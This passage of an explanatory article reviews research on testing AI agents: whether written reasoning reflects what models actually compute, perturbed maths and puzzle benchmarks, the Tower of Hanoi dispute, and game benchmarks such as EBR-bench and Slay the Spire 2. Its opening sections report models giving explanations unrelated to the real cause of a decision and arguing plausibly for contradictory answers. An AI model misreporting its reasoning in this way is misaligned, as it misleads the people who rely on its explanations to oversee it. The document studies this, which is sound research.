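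When the researchers asked why the name was missing, the models gave the inserted reason in only 1% to 18% of cases, depending on the model. Otherwise they offered explanations such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. When the inserted reason was milder, that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name, the models gave it in 14% to 71% of cases. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be somewhat too low, because Hao and colleagues appear to have asked the question even when the model had included the name. Still, someone who asks an agent why it made a design decision may get a reasonable explanation that had nothing to do with the decision.

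### Mazes solved with the wrong reasoning

In the most surprising of these experiments, the model's reasoning was about a different problem from the one it was solving. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (*Beyond Semantics*, 2025) trained small models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a correct path and an ordered list of the squares that A*, a standard search algorithm, had considered while finding that path. Because A* follows exact rules, a program could check every step a model wrote, which is practically impossible for reasoning in ordinary English.

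The researchers then trained another model on the same mazes and paths, but shuffled the search records so that each maze was paired with the record from a different maze. They trained a third model on only the mazes and paths.

| Search records in training | New mazes solved | Correct solutions with a valid search record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | Not applicable |
| From the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
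| From a different maze | 83.3% | 0% |

Writing a search record helped the model a great deal, but records that had nothing to do with the maze helped just as much. On mazes generated by a different method, the model trained on shuffled records solved 89.1%, against 56.2% for the one trained on correct records. Training on a mixture of correct and shuffled records gave worse results than training on either alone, at least until most of the records were shuffled. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that it matters more for the records to be consistent than correct.

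Nobody knows exactly why irrelevant records help. Part of the explanation may be that writing more tokens gives a model more computation before it answers. Since text can improve answers even when its apparent meaning is irrelevant, better performance after written reasoning does not by itself show that the model followed that reasoning.

The maze experiments are much weaker evidence about the agents that build games and compilers. The maze models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of only 944 tokens, and they were trained only on mazes. Further training an existing model of 8 billion parameters on the mazes gave broadly similar results, but that model is still small and the puzzle is the same. A model trained on shuffled records also learns that the records are useless as a guide to the maze, whereas a model trained on ordinary text has had many chances to learn that a correct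 intermediate result helps with the next step.

### Why hard tasks need written steps

In early 2026 METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, based mainly on information from the companies about how the models work. A model performs only a limited number of computations in sequence for each token. According to METR, none of the companies' most capable models could carry out a long chain of dependent steps without writing some of them down.

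METR also measured how the models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning, and ran experiments on how misleading the reasoning can be. The companies said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. That matters because a model trained to write pleasant explanations might produce them regardless of what it was computing.

The limit on computation is strong evidence that hard answers depend on the written reasoning. A reader could still misunderstand that reasoning, since a model could in principle carry an intermediate result forward in words that appear to mean something else. METR's experiment with complex clues makes this less likely, because the reasoning almost always showed steps that a reader could follow. However, the experiment used older models and one kind of task, and the information METR received from the companies in 2026 included observations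 of misleading reasoning.

The maze results and METR's conclusion are compatible. A small model can benefit from writing irrelevant text on one kind of puzzle while a large model needs meaningful notes to design a compiler. The practical question for someone watching an agent is whether it could have produced the result without the notes. A one-line bug fix may need none, so the explanation beside it may have had no effect on the fix. A plan that the agent refers to over several hours of work is much more likely to have shaped the result.

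### Longer reasoning and inconsistent errors

If long tasks depend on long reasoning, it matters what happens to errors as the reasoning grows. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models at least 30 times on most questions and separated their errors into a consistent part (bias) and an inconsistent part (variance):

error = bias² + variance

The study defines "incoherence" as variance divided by total error. A model that chooses the same wrong answer every time has only bias, while one whose answers scatter has a good deal of variance. Incoherence therefore describes how answers differ between runs, not whether the written reasoning makes sense.

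The measure is easiest to understand for programming tasks, where the researchers recorded which tests an agent's code passed. If the code passes a particular test with probability *p*, and a failure counts as an error of 1, the average error is 1 − *p*, of which (1 − *p*)² is bias and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance. The measure is the variance divided by the average error, which equals *p*. The agent's errors therefore count as 90% "incoherent" on a test it passes 90% of the time, and as completely "coherent" on a test it always fails.

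Over many tests, agents with the same average score can differ in incoherence. An agent that always passes the same half of the tests and always fails the rest has an incoherence of 0, while one that passes every test half the time has an incoherence of 50%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The models' errors were less consistent on questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Errors were noticeably less consistent in the longer half of the runs than in the shorter half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

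That comparison doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, performance improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but stayed as inconsistent or became more so on the hardest ones.

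Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics objected that the study's measure of incoherence can't support such a broad claim. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that a model with almost no errors could still score as highly incoherent, while a rock would count as coherent. *from drift to hot mess failures variance in long horizon* reports that one of the study's authors has since suggested a narrower label, something like consistency of errors across samples. It argues that the narrower finding still matters for agents because variation has more chances to cause failure over a long chain of actions.

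If an agent fails in a demonstration after a long run, a second run may fail differently or succeed, so one failure is a poor guide to its limits. Averaging o4-mini's answers over several runs reduced the variance in proportion to the number of runs. A clinic can't average over actions that it can't undo, such as cancelling a patient's appointment.

### Reading an explanation

A coherent explanation is weak evidence that an answer is right. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found that models asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. Someone who saw only one answer would have had no reason to doubt it. The experiments on human judgement also found that people approve more wrong answers when the arguments for them are smoother.

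An explanation is more useful when it contains claims a reader can check. If the agent wrote that it had tested the shuffle, the record of its work should include a command that ran the test. Kambhampati and colleagues exclude such commands from their criticism of reasoning text because commands have a meaning outside the model. A viewer can also edit the plan, for instance by changing the opening hand from seven cards to five, and see whether the finished game deals five. If it does, the program depends on the plan at least to that extent.

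Neither check shows how general the agent is, because a narrow agent could write the same sensible plan and build the same game as a general one. The plan is better evidence of generality if the viewer asks for an unusual rule and both the plan and the game change correctly.

An incoherent explanation is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The maze models reached correct solutions after writing search records that were wrong from beginning to end. Valmeekam and colleagues gave one of the models trained on correct records further training that rewarded only correct paths. Its success rate rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and DeepSeek gave the released version extra training partly to stop this. Models also sometimes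 correct errors in their reasoning without comment.

A false step in an agent's written reasoning deserves more attention when the task is hard, because later steps are more likely to depend on it. The reader can correct the step and let the agent continue, or rerun the task. If the result stays the same, the error probably made little difference. If an agent gives a confused account of a program that works, a user has good reason to distrust its later explanations, but should judge its programming by testing the program.

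## Tests that change a familiar task

An agent that has built a card game might not be able to build a slightly different one. A tester can check this directly by changing the task's surface details or one of its rules, while keeping the required ability the same, and comparing the agent's success on the old and new versions. An agent with the general ability should do about as well on both, but one that relies on having seen the familiar version many times in training should do worse on the new one.

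Researchers have mostly used this method on short questions, which are easy to change in a controlled way. Suppose the original question is, "A clinic saw 17 patients in the morning and 8 in the afternoon. How many did it see that day?" The answer is 25.

| Kind of change | Example | Right answer | Weakness it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Eight people came after lunch and 17 before. How many came in all?" | 25 | Dependence on familiar phrasing |
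| New numbers | 26 patients in the morning and 13 in the afternoon | 39 | A memorised answer |
| Irrelevant addition | "Three of the afternoon patients were late." | 25 | A habit of using every number given |
| Altered rule | All the numbers are in base 9 | 26 | Applying the usual rule regardless |
| Greater length | Forty sessions to add up instead of two | A longer sum | A method that breaks down on long problems |

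In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, so "17" means one nine and seven ones. Adding eight gives two nines and six ones, or "26".

The first three changes don't alter the method needed to solve the task. The last two demand more of the solver, which has to apply the method under a strange rule or for longer, so a failure is harder to interpret. A wholly unfamiliar game is a different kind of test because there is no familiar version to compare it with.

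### Altered rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered the rules of 11 tasks, most of which had a well-known standard form. They asked models to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and to find chords on a guitar with one or two strings retuned. In a programming task, the models had to use "ThonPy", an invented language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

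A model might fail such a task only because it overlooked or misunderstood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added comprehension checks, which applied the same rule to a much easier task. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. A model that answers 20 when given 18 has taken into account that base 9 has no digit 9.

Wu and colleagues tested four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2), which generally did much worse under the altered rules. Some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstanding does not explain most of its failures. But on most tasks the models still did better than guessing, and those that did best on the ordinary version tended to do best on the altered one. The researchers concluded that general skill and memorised procedures coexist in the same model.

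The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rare. Familiarity explains this pattern better than difficulty does, since base 16 needs six extra digits and most people would probably find it harder than base 9. This helps answer the objection that the models did worse on the altered tasks because those tasks were harder. Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between base 10 and the others but did not close it for bases 9, 11 and 16.

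### New numbers and irrelevant facts

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made much smaller changes. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems so widely used that models may have seen its test questions in training. They replaced the names and numbers with blanks and filled in each question 50 different ways. They also wrote versions with extra conditions and versions with an added statement that should not affect the answer.

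In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The kiwis' size doesn't affect the count, so Oliver has 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted five.

The full study covered 25 models. These four show the range among the more capable ones. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

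| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current language models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated steps from their training data. The table only weakly supports such a general claim. Changing the numbers made no real difference to GPT-4o's scores, and o1-preview still did well when conditions were added. Only the irrelevant statements caused every model's score to fall sharply.

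Some of those statements were not obviously irrelevant. One question asks how much more 10 loaves of bread cost than 10 muffins, and mentions that the buyer will donate three loaves and two muffins. The expected answer ignores the donation. Both o1 models subtracted the donated items, and a person might too, because school problems seldom mention a number for no reason. To see whether models could learn to ignore such statements, Mirzadeh and colleagues showed them eight worked examples that did so. This did not help Llama 3 8B or Phi-3, so those small models probably had a deeper problem than misreading the questioner's intentions.

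The smaller drops, from new names and numbers, led to a dispute over statistics. The original analysis treated each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact, but a score on so few questions is partly luck. Critics prefer a test that allows for uncertainty in the scores on both the original and the new questions, and Mirzadeh and colleagues now acknowledge that the drops are not statistically significant under that test. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-tested 20 models and found a significant effect in only eight. The new questions also tended to contain larger numbers, which partly or fully explained the decline in several cases. Only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns from training.

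Later models cope better with these changes, though small ones still struggle. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, in increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. Irrelevant context caused a collapse in only one tested model, GPT-4o mini, and the stronger models mostly handled changes in wording and format. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports that three small open models still scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. Extra training on how the quantities in a problem are related raised the score of one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, from 52.9% to 79.6%. Such a weakness can therefore come from a model's training rather than from a general limit of language models.

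Researchers continue to design harder versions of familiar tests. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) keeps the GSM8K stories but redefines the four arithmetic signs for each problem, so remembering the original answer doesn't help. In one problem, for example, "+" might mean "add the numbers, then subtract 2".

### The dispute over longer puzzles

In June 2025, a paper from Apple started an argument about how models perform when a puzzle keeps its rules but gets longer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave four kinds of puzzle to models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

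The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi. The solver must move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

The models solved short puzzles but almost none beyond a certain size. As they approached that size, they began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them a step-by-step algorithm made no meaningful difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

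*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the test for the models' failures. In Tower of Hanoi, the models had to list every move, at about 10 tokens each, within a limit of 64,000 tokens, so a solution for 13 disks would not fit. Some models stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer short. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but the test still scored every answer as a failure.

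Lawsen also changed the form of the answer by asking models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks. Several models succeeded with "very high accuracy", in under 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen ran too few trials to give a firm success rate.

Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper, removing the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but the collapse remained. With eight disks, which fit easily within the token limit, the first mistake typically came at around move 40 of 255. In River Crossing, models failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. Lawsen had already conceded that most models collapsed well before the token limit, and suggested that they misjudge how much room they have. That could explain why a list of moves stops early, but it does not explain a wrong move well.

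Even a genuine collapse doesn't necessarily mean that a model loses an ability at some size. For example, the model might make each move correctly with a fixed probability, with its errors independent of each other.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

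If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, adding a few disks takes it from likely to succeed to almost certain to fail, even though its accuracy per move hasn't changed. Shojaee and colleagues deny that randomness in the choice of words causes the collapse, because it persisted when they made DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable next token. But a model can make mistakes without randomness, so that experiment doesn't rule out a constant error rate. River Crossing is better evidence against one, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, and a constant error rate would not differ so much between puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues think that models may have seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training, which would make this another effect of familiarity, like the one Wu and colleagues found with number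 bases.

In October 2025, Su, Marques and colleagues published a follow-up, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, which connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a simulated Tower of Hanoi. The model made one move at a time instead of writing out a whole solution. The simulation blocked illegal moves and returned the new position after each move, so the model no longer had to keep track of the disks itself.

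This did not prevent the collapse, which came at a smaller number of disks than when the same models wrote out the full list. The models kept returning to earlier positions and often repeated what they had done there. This result counts against the view that the answer format alone had hidden the ability. But Su and colleagues ran each test only once, and in the simulation they used versions of the models without extended reasoning, whereas the dispute was about models that have it. The models also could not write a program to do the moving.

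Shojaee and colleagues object to accepting a program as the answer, because standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data and a model might recall one without understanding it. This is a fair objection to Lawsen's test, and changing a rule of the puzzle would help to address it. For example, a tester could forbid direct moves between two of the pegs and ask for a program that solves the new puzzle.

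The collapse matters more for some kinds of work than for others. Today's agents can usually write and run code, so failing to recite 255 moves is weak evidence that an agent couldn't build a working Tower of Hanoi game. The failure is more relevant to long jobs that no short program can do, such as reading several hundred patients' letters and keeping track of who needs an appointment.

### Rewording a task the model has mastered

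The studies so far looked for tasks on which a small change would make models do worse. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that this gives a skewed picture, because researchers rarely check the tasks that models already do well.

In one study, researchers tested nine models on six sets of questions, ranging from judging whether a film review is positive to graduate-level science. They took 100 questions from each set and asked each one in 24 ways, changing the wording, the number of worked examples or the randomness setting, or adding meaningless characters. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

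Robustness rose with accuracy, which accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness across all combinations of model and question set. On the film reviews, where every model was 95% to 97% accurate, the models gave 24 matching answers on 81% to 94% of the questions. If errors had fallen at random, that figure would have been 33% to 54%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models become robust once they master a task, and that researchers may not need to put as much effort into measuring robustness separately.

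Part of this relationship is built into the measure, because a model that is nearly always right must also be highly consistent. The comparison with random errors also assumes that every question is equally hard, but most reviews are easy to judge and a few are ambiguous, so errors would cluster on the ambiguous ones even in a model with no special robustness. The measure also depends only on consistency, so a model that gave the same wrong answer 24 times would count as robust.

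Models with similar accuracy can also differ in how consistently they answer. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two OpenAI models differed by only one percentage point in accuracy, but the larger gave 24 matching answers on 78% of the questions, while the smaller did so on 56%.

The study included no closed models, such as those from Anthropic or Google, and it used only changes that preserve the task's meaning, the mildest of the five kinds. It is good evidence that a model that does very well on a task will usually still do well when the task is reworded, but it doesn't show whether the model would do well if a rule were changed.

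### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues tested newer models on both repetition and close variants. In each of their 136 question families, three variants change the names, order or layout of an original question but require the same skill. In one counting family, the task is to say how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

Every model answered every question six times. If *c* of the six answers were right, the estimated chance that four tries would all succeed is

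C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways of choosing *b* things from *a*. The result is 1 for six right answers, one third for five, one fifteenth for four and 0 for three or fewer. Multiplying the results for the four versions gives the family's score. A single wrong answer in 24 tries therefore cuts the score from 1 to one third.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 (four versions, four tries each) |
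|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Models with similar scores on single tries differ more on the stricter score. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and 29.4 points behind in the second.

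On average, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Failing one version was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had just one troublesome version. The models' weak spots are therefore much narrower than skills like "counting" or "reading a picture", which makes them hard for a user to learn and avoid.

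Different models often failed the same version of a task. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. They answered it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, but gave only 11 wrong answers on the other three versions combined. Something about that version evidently made it harder for AI models in general, even though Kelly and colleagues had checked that its logic matched the others'.

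Only 8% of the wrong answers were the kind of error that Wu and colleagues had looked for, in which the model overlooked the detail that had changed and solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false assumption in the question. Even on the strict measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the mathematical and symbolic questions, many of which require following an arbitrary rule exactly.

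These results are closer to those of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. In both papers, models that were right about 96% of the time were fully consistent on roughly 80% to 95% of the items, although their measures of consistency differ. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues consider this reliable enough for use, while Kelly and colleagues consider it a serious gap. A clinic could accept this level of consistency for drafting newsletters but not for checking doses.

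### When failure hides an ability

Wu and colleagues relate their results to linguists' distinction between competence and performance. A person who understands place value can add in base 9, but slowly, and may make mistakes under time pressure. Those mistakes would not show that the person can't add. Similarly, a model can fail a varied task for reasons other than a missing ability, and each reason needs its own control.

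*The variation may be harder.* Base 11 has an extra digit, and a musician who transposes a melody may first recall it in the usual key, which adds a step. In the first section's calculation, one failed variation lowered the probability that an agent was general from 50% to 11%, because a general agent failed only one variation in ten. If the variation were so hard that a general agent failed half the time and a narrow one nine times in ten, the same failure would lower the probability only to 36%. A tester can reduce this problem by keeping the numbers the same size, which GSM-Symbolic did not quite do, and by including some unfamiliar but easy variations. Comparing a rare change with a common one that is at least as hard, such as base 9 with base 16, helps separate the effects of difficulty and familiarity.

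People may also fail tests that change a familiar task. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that a schoolchild with real understanding would not be confused by a change of names, but gave no results for children. Kelly and colleagues tested people without tools on the 315 original questions they first considered. These people were right 80.3% of the time, and a reviewer attributed nearly all the errors to the people rather than the questions. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. Accuracy on the final set was higher, at 90.8%, partly because Kelly and colleagues had dropped the questions that fewer than three of the four people solved.

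People saw only the original question in each family, and only once. If their errors were independent, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would have a 68% chance of getting all four versions right. The real figure is probably higher, because errors cluster, but nobody has measured it. Until someone does, the exam can show that models are inconsistent but not that they are less consistent than people. It does show that models and people have trouble with different kinds of questions. People did best on questions about images, where the models did worst, and worst on mathematics and language, where the models did better, so testers need a human comparison for each kind of question.

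*The required format or the settings may get in the way.* The models Lawsen tested could write a program for the Tower of Hanoi when they could not list the moves. Testers can control for this by asking for the same ability in more than one form and checking that the answer fits within the output limit. They can also use comprehension checks, as Wu and colleagues did, to see whether the model understood the instruction. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its strict score on mathematical and symbolic questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. A tester who used only the low setting would have badly underestimated the model on these questions. The same change raised its score on questions about images only from 66.8% to 69.9%, so more reasoning does not help equally with every kind of question.

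Some failures are unrelated to the task. A safety filter blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's answers to these harmless questions, and counting the blocked answers as correct would raise its strict score from 63.0% to 67.4%. A blocked answer still leaves the user without a response, but it is not a mistake in reasoning.

*The question may be faulty.* The unsolvable River Crossing puzzles are one example, and such faults are common even in careful work. Kelly and colleagues discarded the questions that people found too hard, which left 251 families. They then audited these and removed 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording, a wrong official answer or a variant that changed the logic. When a model fails a variation, the tester should first check that somebody can solve it.

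If an agent still fails with these controls in place, and fails again when the tester reruns the task, that is good evidence of a real gap in its capability. The gap may still be narrow, as it was in the task families where only one version caused trouble.

A pass can also mislead, because the model may have practised the "unusual" condition in training. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies that develop the models knows how often such conditions appear in training data. Kelly and colleagues have withheld 432 of their 544 questions so that developers cannot train models on them.

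### From short questions to projects

None of these tests varied a whole software project. Kelly and colleagues deliberately left out tools and scaffolds, and list agent tasks as future work.

Some inspections of agents' projects are close to variation tests. The randomly generated C programs tested Anthropic's compiler on new inputs under the same rules, much as GSM-Symbolic tested models on new numbers, and the compiler handled most of them. Jurkovic's request for the complete card games tested the agent on a longer task, and it did much worse, though there was only one run of each game.

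The compiler's developers and reviewers reported no test with an altered rule. A tester could ask for a compiler for a language identical to C except that it numbers the items in a list from 1, as ThonPy does. The agent could still borrow most of its design from existing compilers, but copying them too closely would produce programs that read the wrong item. As controls, the tester would again need to confirm that the agent had understood the rule, let it run its own tests, and find out how often experienced programmers make the same mistake.

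## Tests on unfamiliar games and tools

Changing a rule leaves most of a task familiar. An agent asked to write code in a version of C that numbers list items from 1 can still use almost everything it learned about ordinary C. To see how an agent performs when it can use much less of what it learned, testers look for tasks so new, obscure or secret that its training data probably did not cover them.

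New games suit this purpose. A game comes with its own rules and goals, so a beginner needs little outside knowledge, and a computer can keep score. An agent can also start again after losing, which lets testers see whether it learns from earlier attempts. Testers can also keep a game secret so that nobody can memorise it. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems on original puzzle games, does this with some of its games.

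### One board game, up to 30 attempts

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, a test in which agents repeatedly play the board game Earthborne Rangers. The player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives while dealing with dangerous animals and other obstacles. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, chose the game because it is obscure, consists almost entirely of cards with text, and requires both long-term strategy and good play from turn to turn. Because Epoch AI also wanted a game at which agents would start out weak but could improve, the test can't show how common such weaknesses are.

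Each agent played the first five in-game days 10 or 30 times. This part of the game takes a person two to four hours and has 21 objectives. The agents had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and they could keep notes. Epoch AI told them that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count, so they could use the rest for practice. Yet the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives that one expert had reached.

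The agents' main tactical weakness was in managing fatigue, the game's form of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. A player who ignores a hostile animal to pursue an objective therefore loses time as well as cards.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | About 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | About 7.7 |
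| Random play | 3.5 | About 5.3 |

These figures fit a simple formula, in which a deck of 24 cards loses one card a round in any case:

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

The agents' fatigue was almost halfway between a random player's and an expert's. But because of the division, they gained only a quarter of the extra rounds an expert gains over a random player.

The agents also did little to find a better deck. Players choose among four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which makes 32 basic types of deck, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. During practice, each model used its most common type in at least half of its playthroughs, and one used the same type every time. The older models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 each tried at least four times as many decks as Opus 4.8 did. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended practice playthroughs 21 to 24 as fast as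 it could to reach the ones that counted.

Epoch AI then gave the agents a guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of. This raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. In informal experiments, Epoch AI also let agents run code and use the Claude Code and Codex scaffolds, but saw no significant improvement.

The flat scores were good evidence that these agents weren't learning much from practice, but weaker evidence about how well agents handle an unfamiliar game at first. Epoch AI guessed that new human players would complete between 0 and 8 objectives, mostly towards the lower end, and expected the agents to beat many of those players on a first attempt.

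### What changed within three months

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the test's regularly updated page, describes later changes that complicate the July result. The first version used one to three runs per model, and Epoch AI increased this to at least ten. It also rewrote the strategy guide to recommend a specific deck and list the steps to a high score. The new guide helped the agents more, so the effect in July was small partly because of the original guide.

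When an agent's working memory fills up, the software replaces its long history with a summary, a process called compaction. The timing of compaction mattered about as much as the original guide had. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, when compaction happened at 250,000 tokens instead of near the model's limit. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier compaction.

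Epoch AI also recruited 15 people through its researchers' personal and professional networks, and 13 finished. They used a text interface much like the agents' and had up to 60 hours to play ten times. The better of their last two scores counted. The best participant completed all 21 objectives, but some of the participants already knew the game.

To measure learning in agents, Epoch AI now compares separate runs:

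learning score = best of two scored playthroughs after practice − best of two playthroughs without practice

Comparing an agent's early and late playthroughs would be less informative, since the agent might deliberately try risky strategies while the score didn't count. At the end of July, learning scores were around zero or negative. The title of the July report was out of date by October, when Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting and other leading models gained two or three.

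The biggest improvement came from GPT-6 Astra in September. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing the work of one of the test's creators, reports that Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting a single card that lets a player avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best human participant had also used the card, and earlier models had played it without discovering how powerful it was.

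Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure more than whether a model could find one trick. Several other leading models scored about the same without the card. Finding the card was a real success at learning the game, but someone who saw only Astra's perfect scores might have credited it with skills that the card made unnecessary. Astra's published score comes from runs under the ban. Since its release, leading models have on average beaten the median human participant, and they occasionally match the best.

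### A new boss in Slay the Spire 2

Slay the Spire 2 came out in March 2026, too late to be in the training data of the models then available. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* describes one person's experience of having Claude play it for a night, at a cost of $100. The author, who works on AI agents for physics research, had played the first game for more than 200 hours. A program turned everything on the screen into text, and the agent kept notes that carried over from one game to the next.

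Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then Claude Opus 4.6 played four games as the Necrobinder, a new character, and never beat the first major boss. The Necrobinder has a skeletal companion called Osty, who absorbs damage, and a card that hits harder the healthier Osty is, so strengthening Osty helps with both defence and attack. The agent received a plain description of this every turn but never built its play around Osty.

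Opus then played the Ironclad, a character carried over from the first game, and did noticeably better. In one fight it weakened an enemy, drank a strength potion and played a card that struck twice, so the three effects multiplied. It got deep into the game's second act before meeting a new boss, a giant sandworm.

The sandworm starts a countdown at 4 and adds six cards named Frantic Escape to the player's deck. Playing one raises the countdown by 1. The countdown's description only hints at what happens at zero. Opus wrote that it didn't know and decided "to be safe" to leave the cards alone and watch, and its character died four turns later.

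The same month, Opus 4.6 had rebuilt the first Slay the Spire for Jurkovic. A person who could program that game would almost certainly see why a countdown with an escape card is dangerous, so an observer could easily have expected the same of the agent.

The author concluded that Claude performs well when a situation resembles its training data and very badly when it doesn't. The case fits that explanation, but it also fits others. The Ironclad is a simpler character than the Necrobinder, so Opus may have done better with the Ironclad because that game was easier. Sonnet had also filled the shared notes with remarks about items from its own games, which led Opus to treat those items as its own. There was no human beginner for comparison and only one fight with the sandworm, although the author called the game a near-perfect controlled experiment.

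In its notes, Opus recorded enemies' attack patterns accurately, but neither model ever wrote down a question or a plan to answer it, even when its output expressed confusion about a rule. When the agent skipped a reward, the game returned it to a screen that still listed that reward, and the agent reopened the reward every time, dozens of times in all.

By July another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had beaten one of Slay the Spire 2's randomised daily challenges, but that was a single demonstration. Epoch AI's SpireClimb test, published in October, measured how often models win Slay the Spire and its sequel. According to Epoch AI, leading models could barely beat Slay the Spire months earlier, but now won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. A new game is a good test of how models handle unfamiliar tasks for only a short time. Players have been writing about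 the sequel since March, so newer models may have read advice about it.

### Building with blocks

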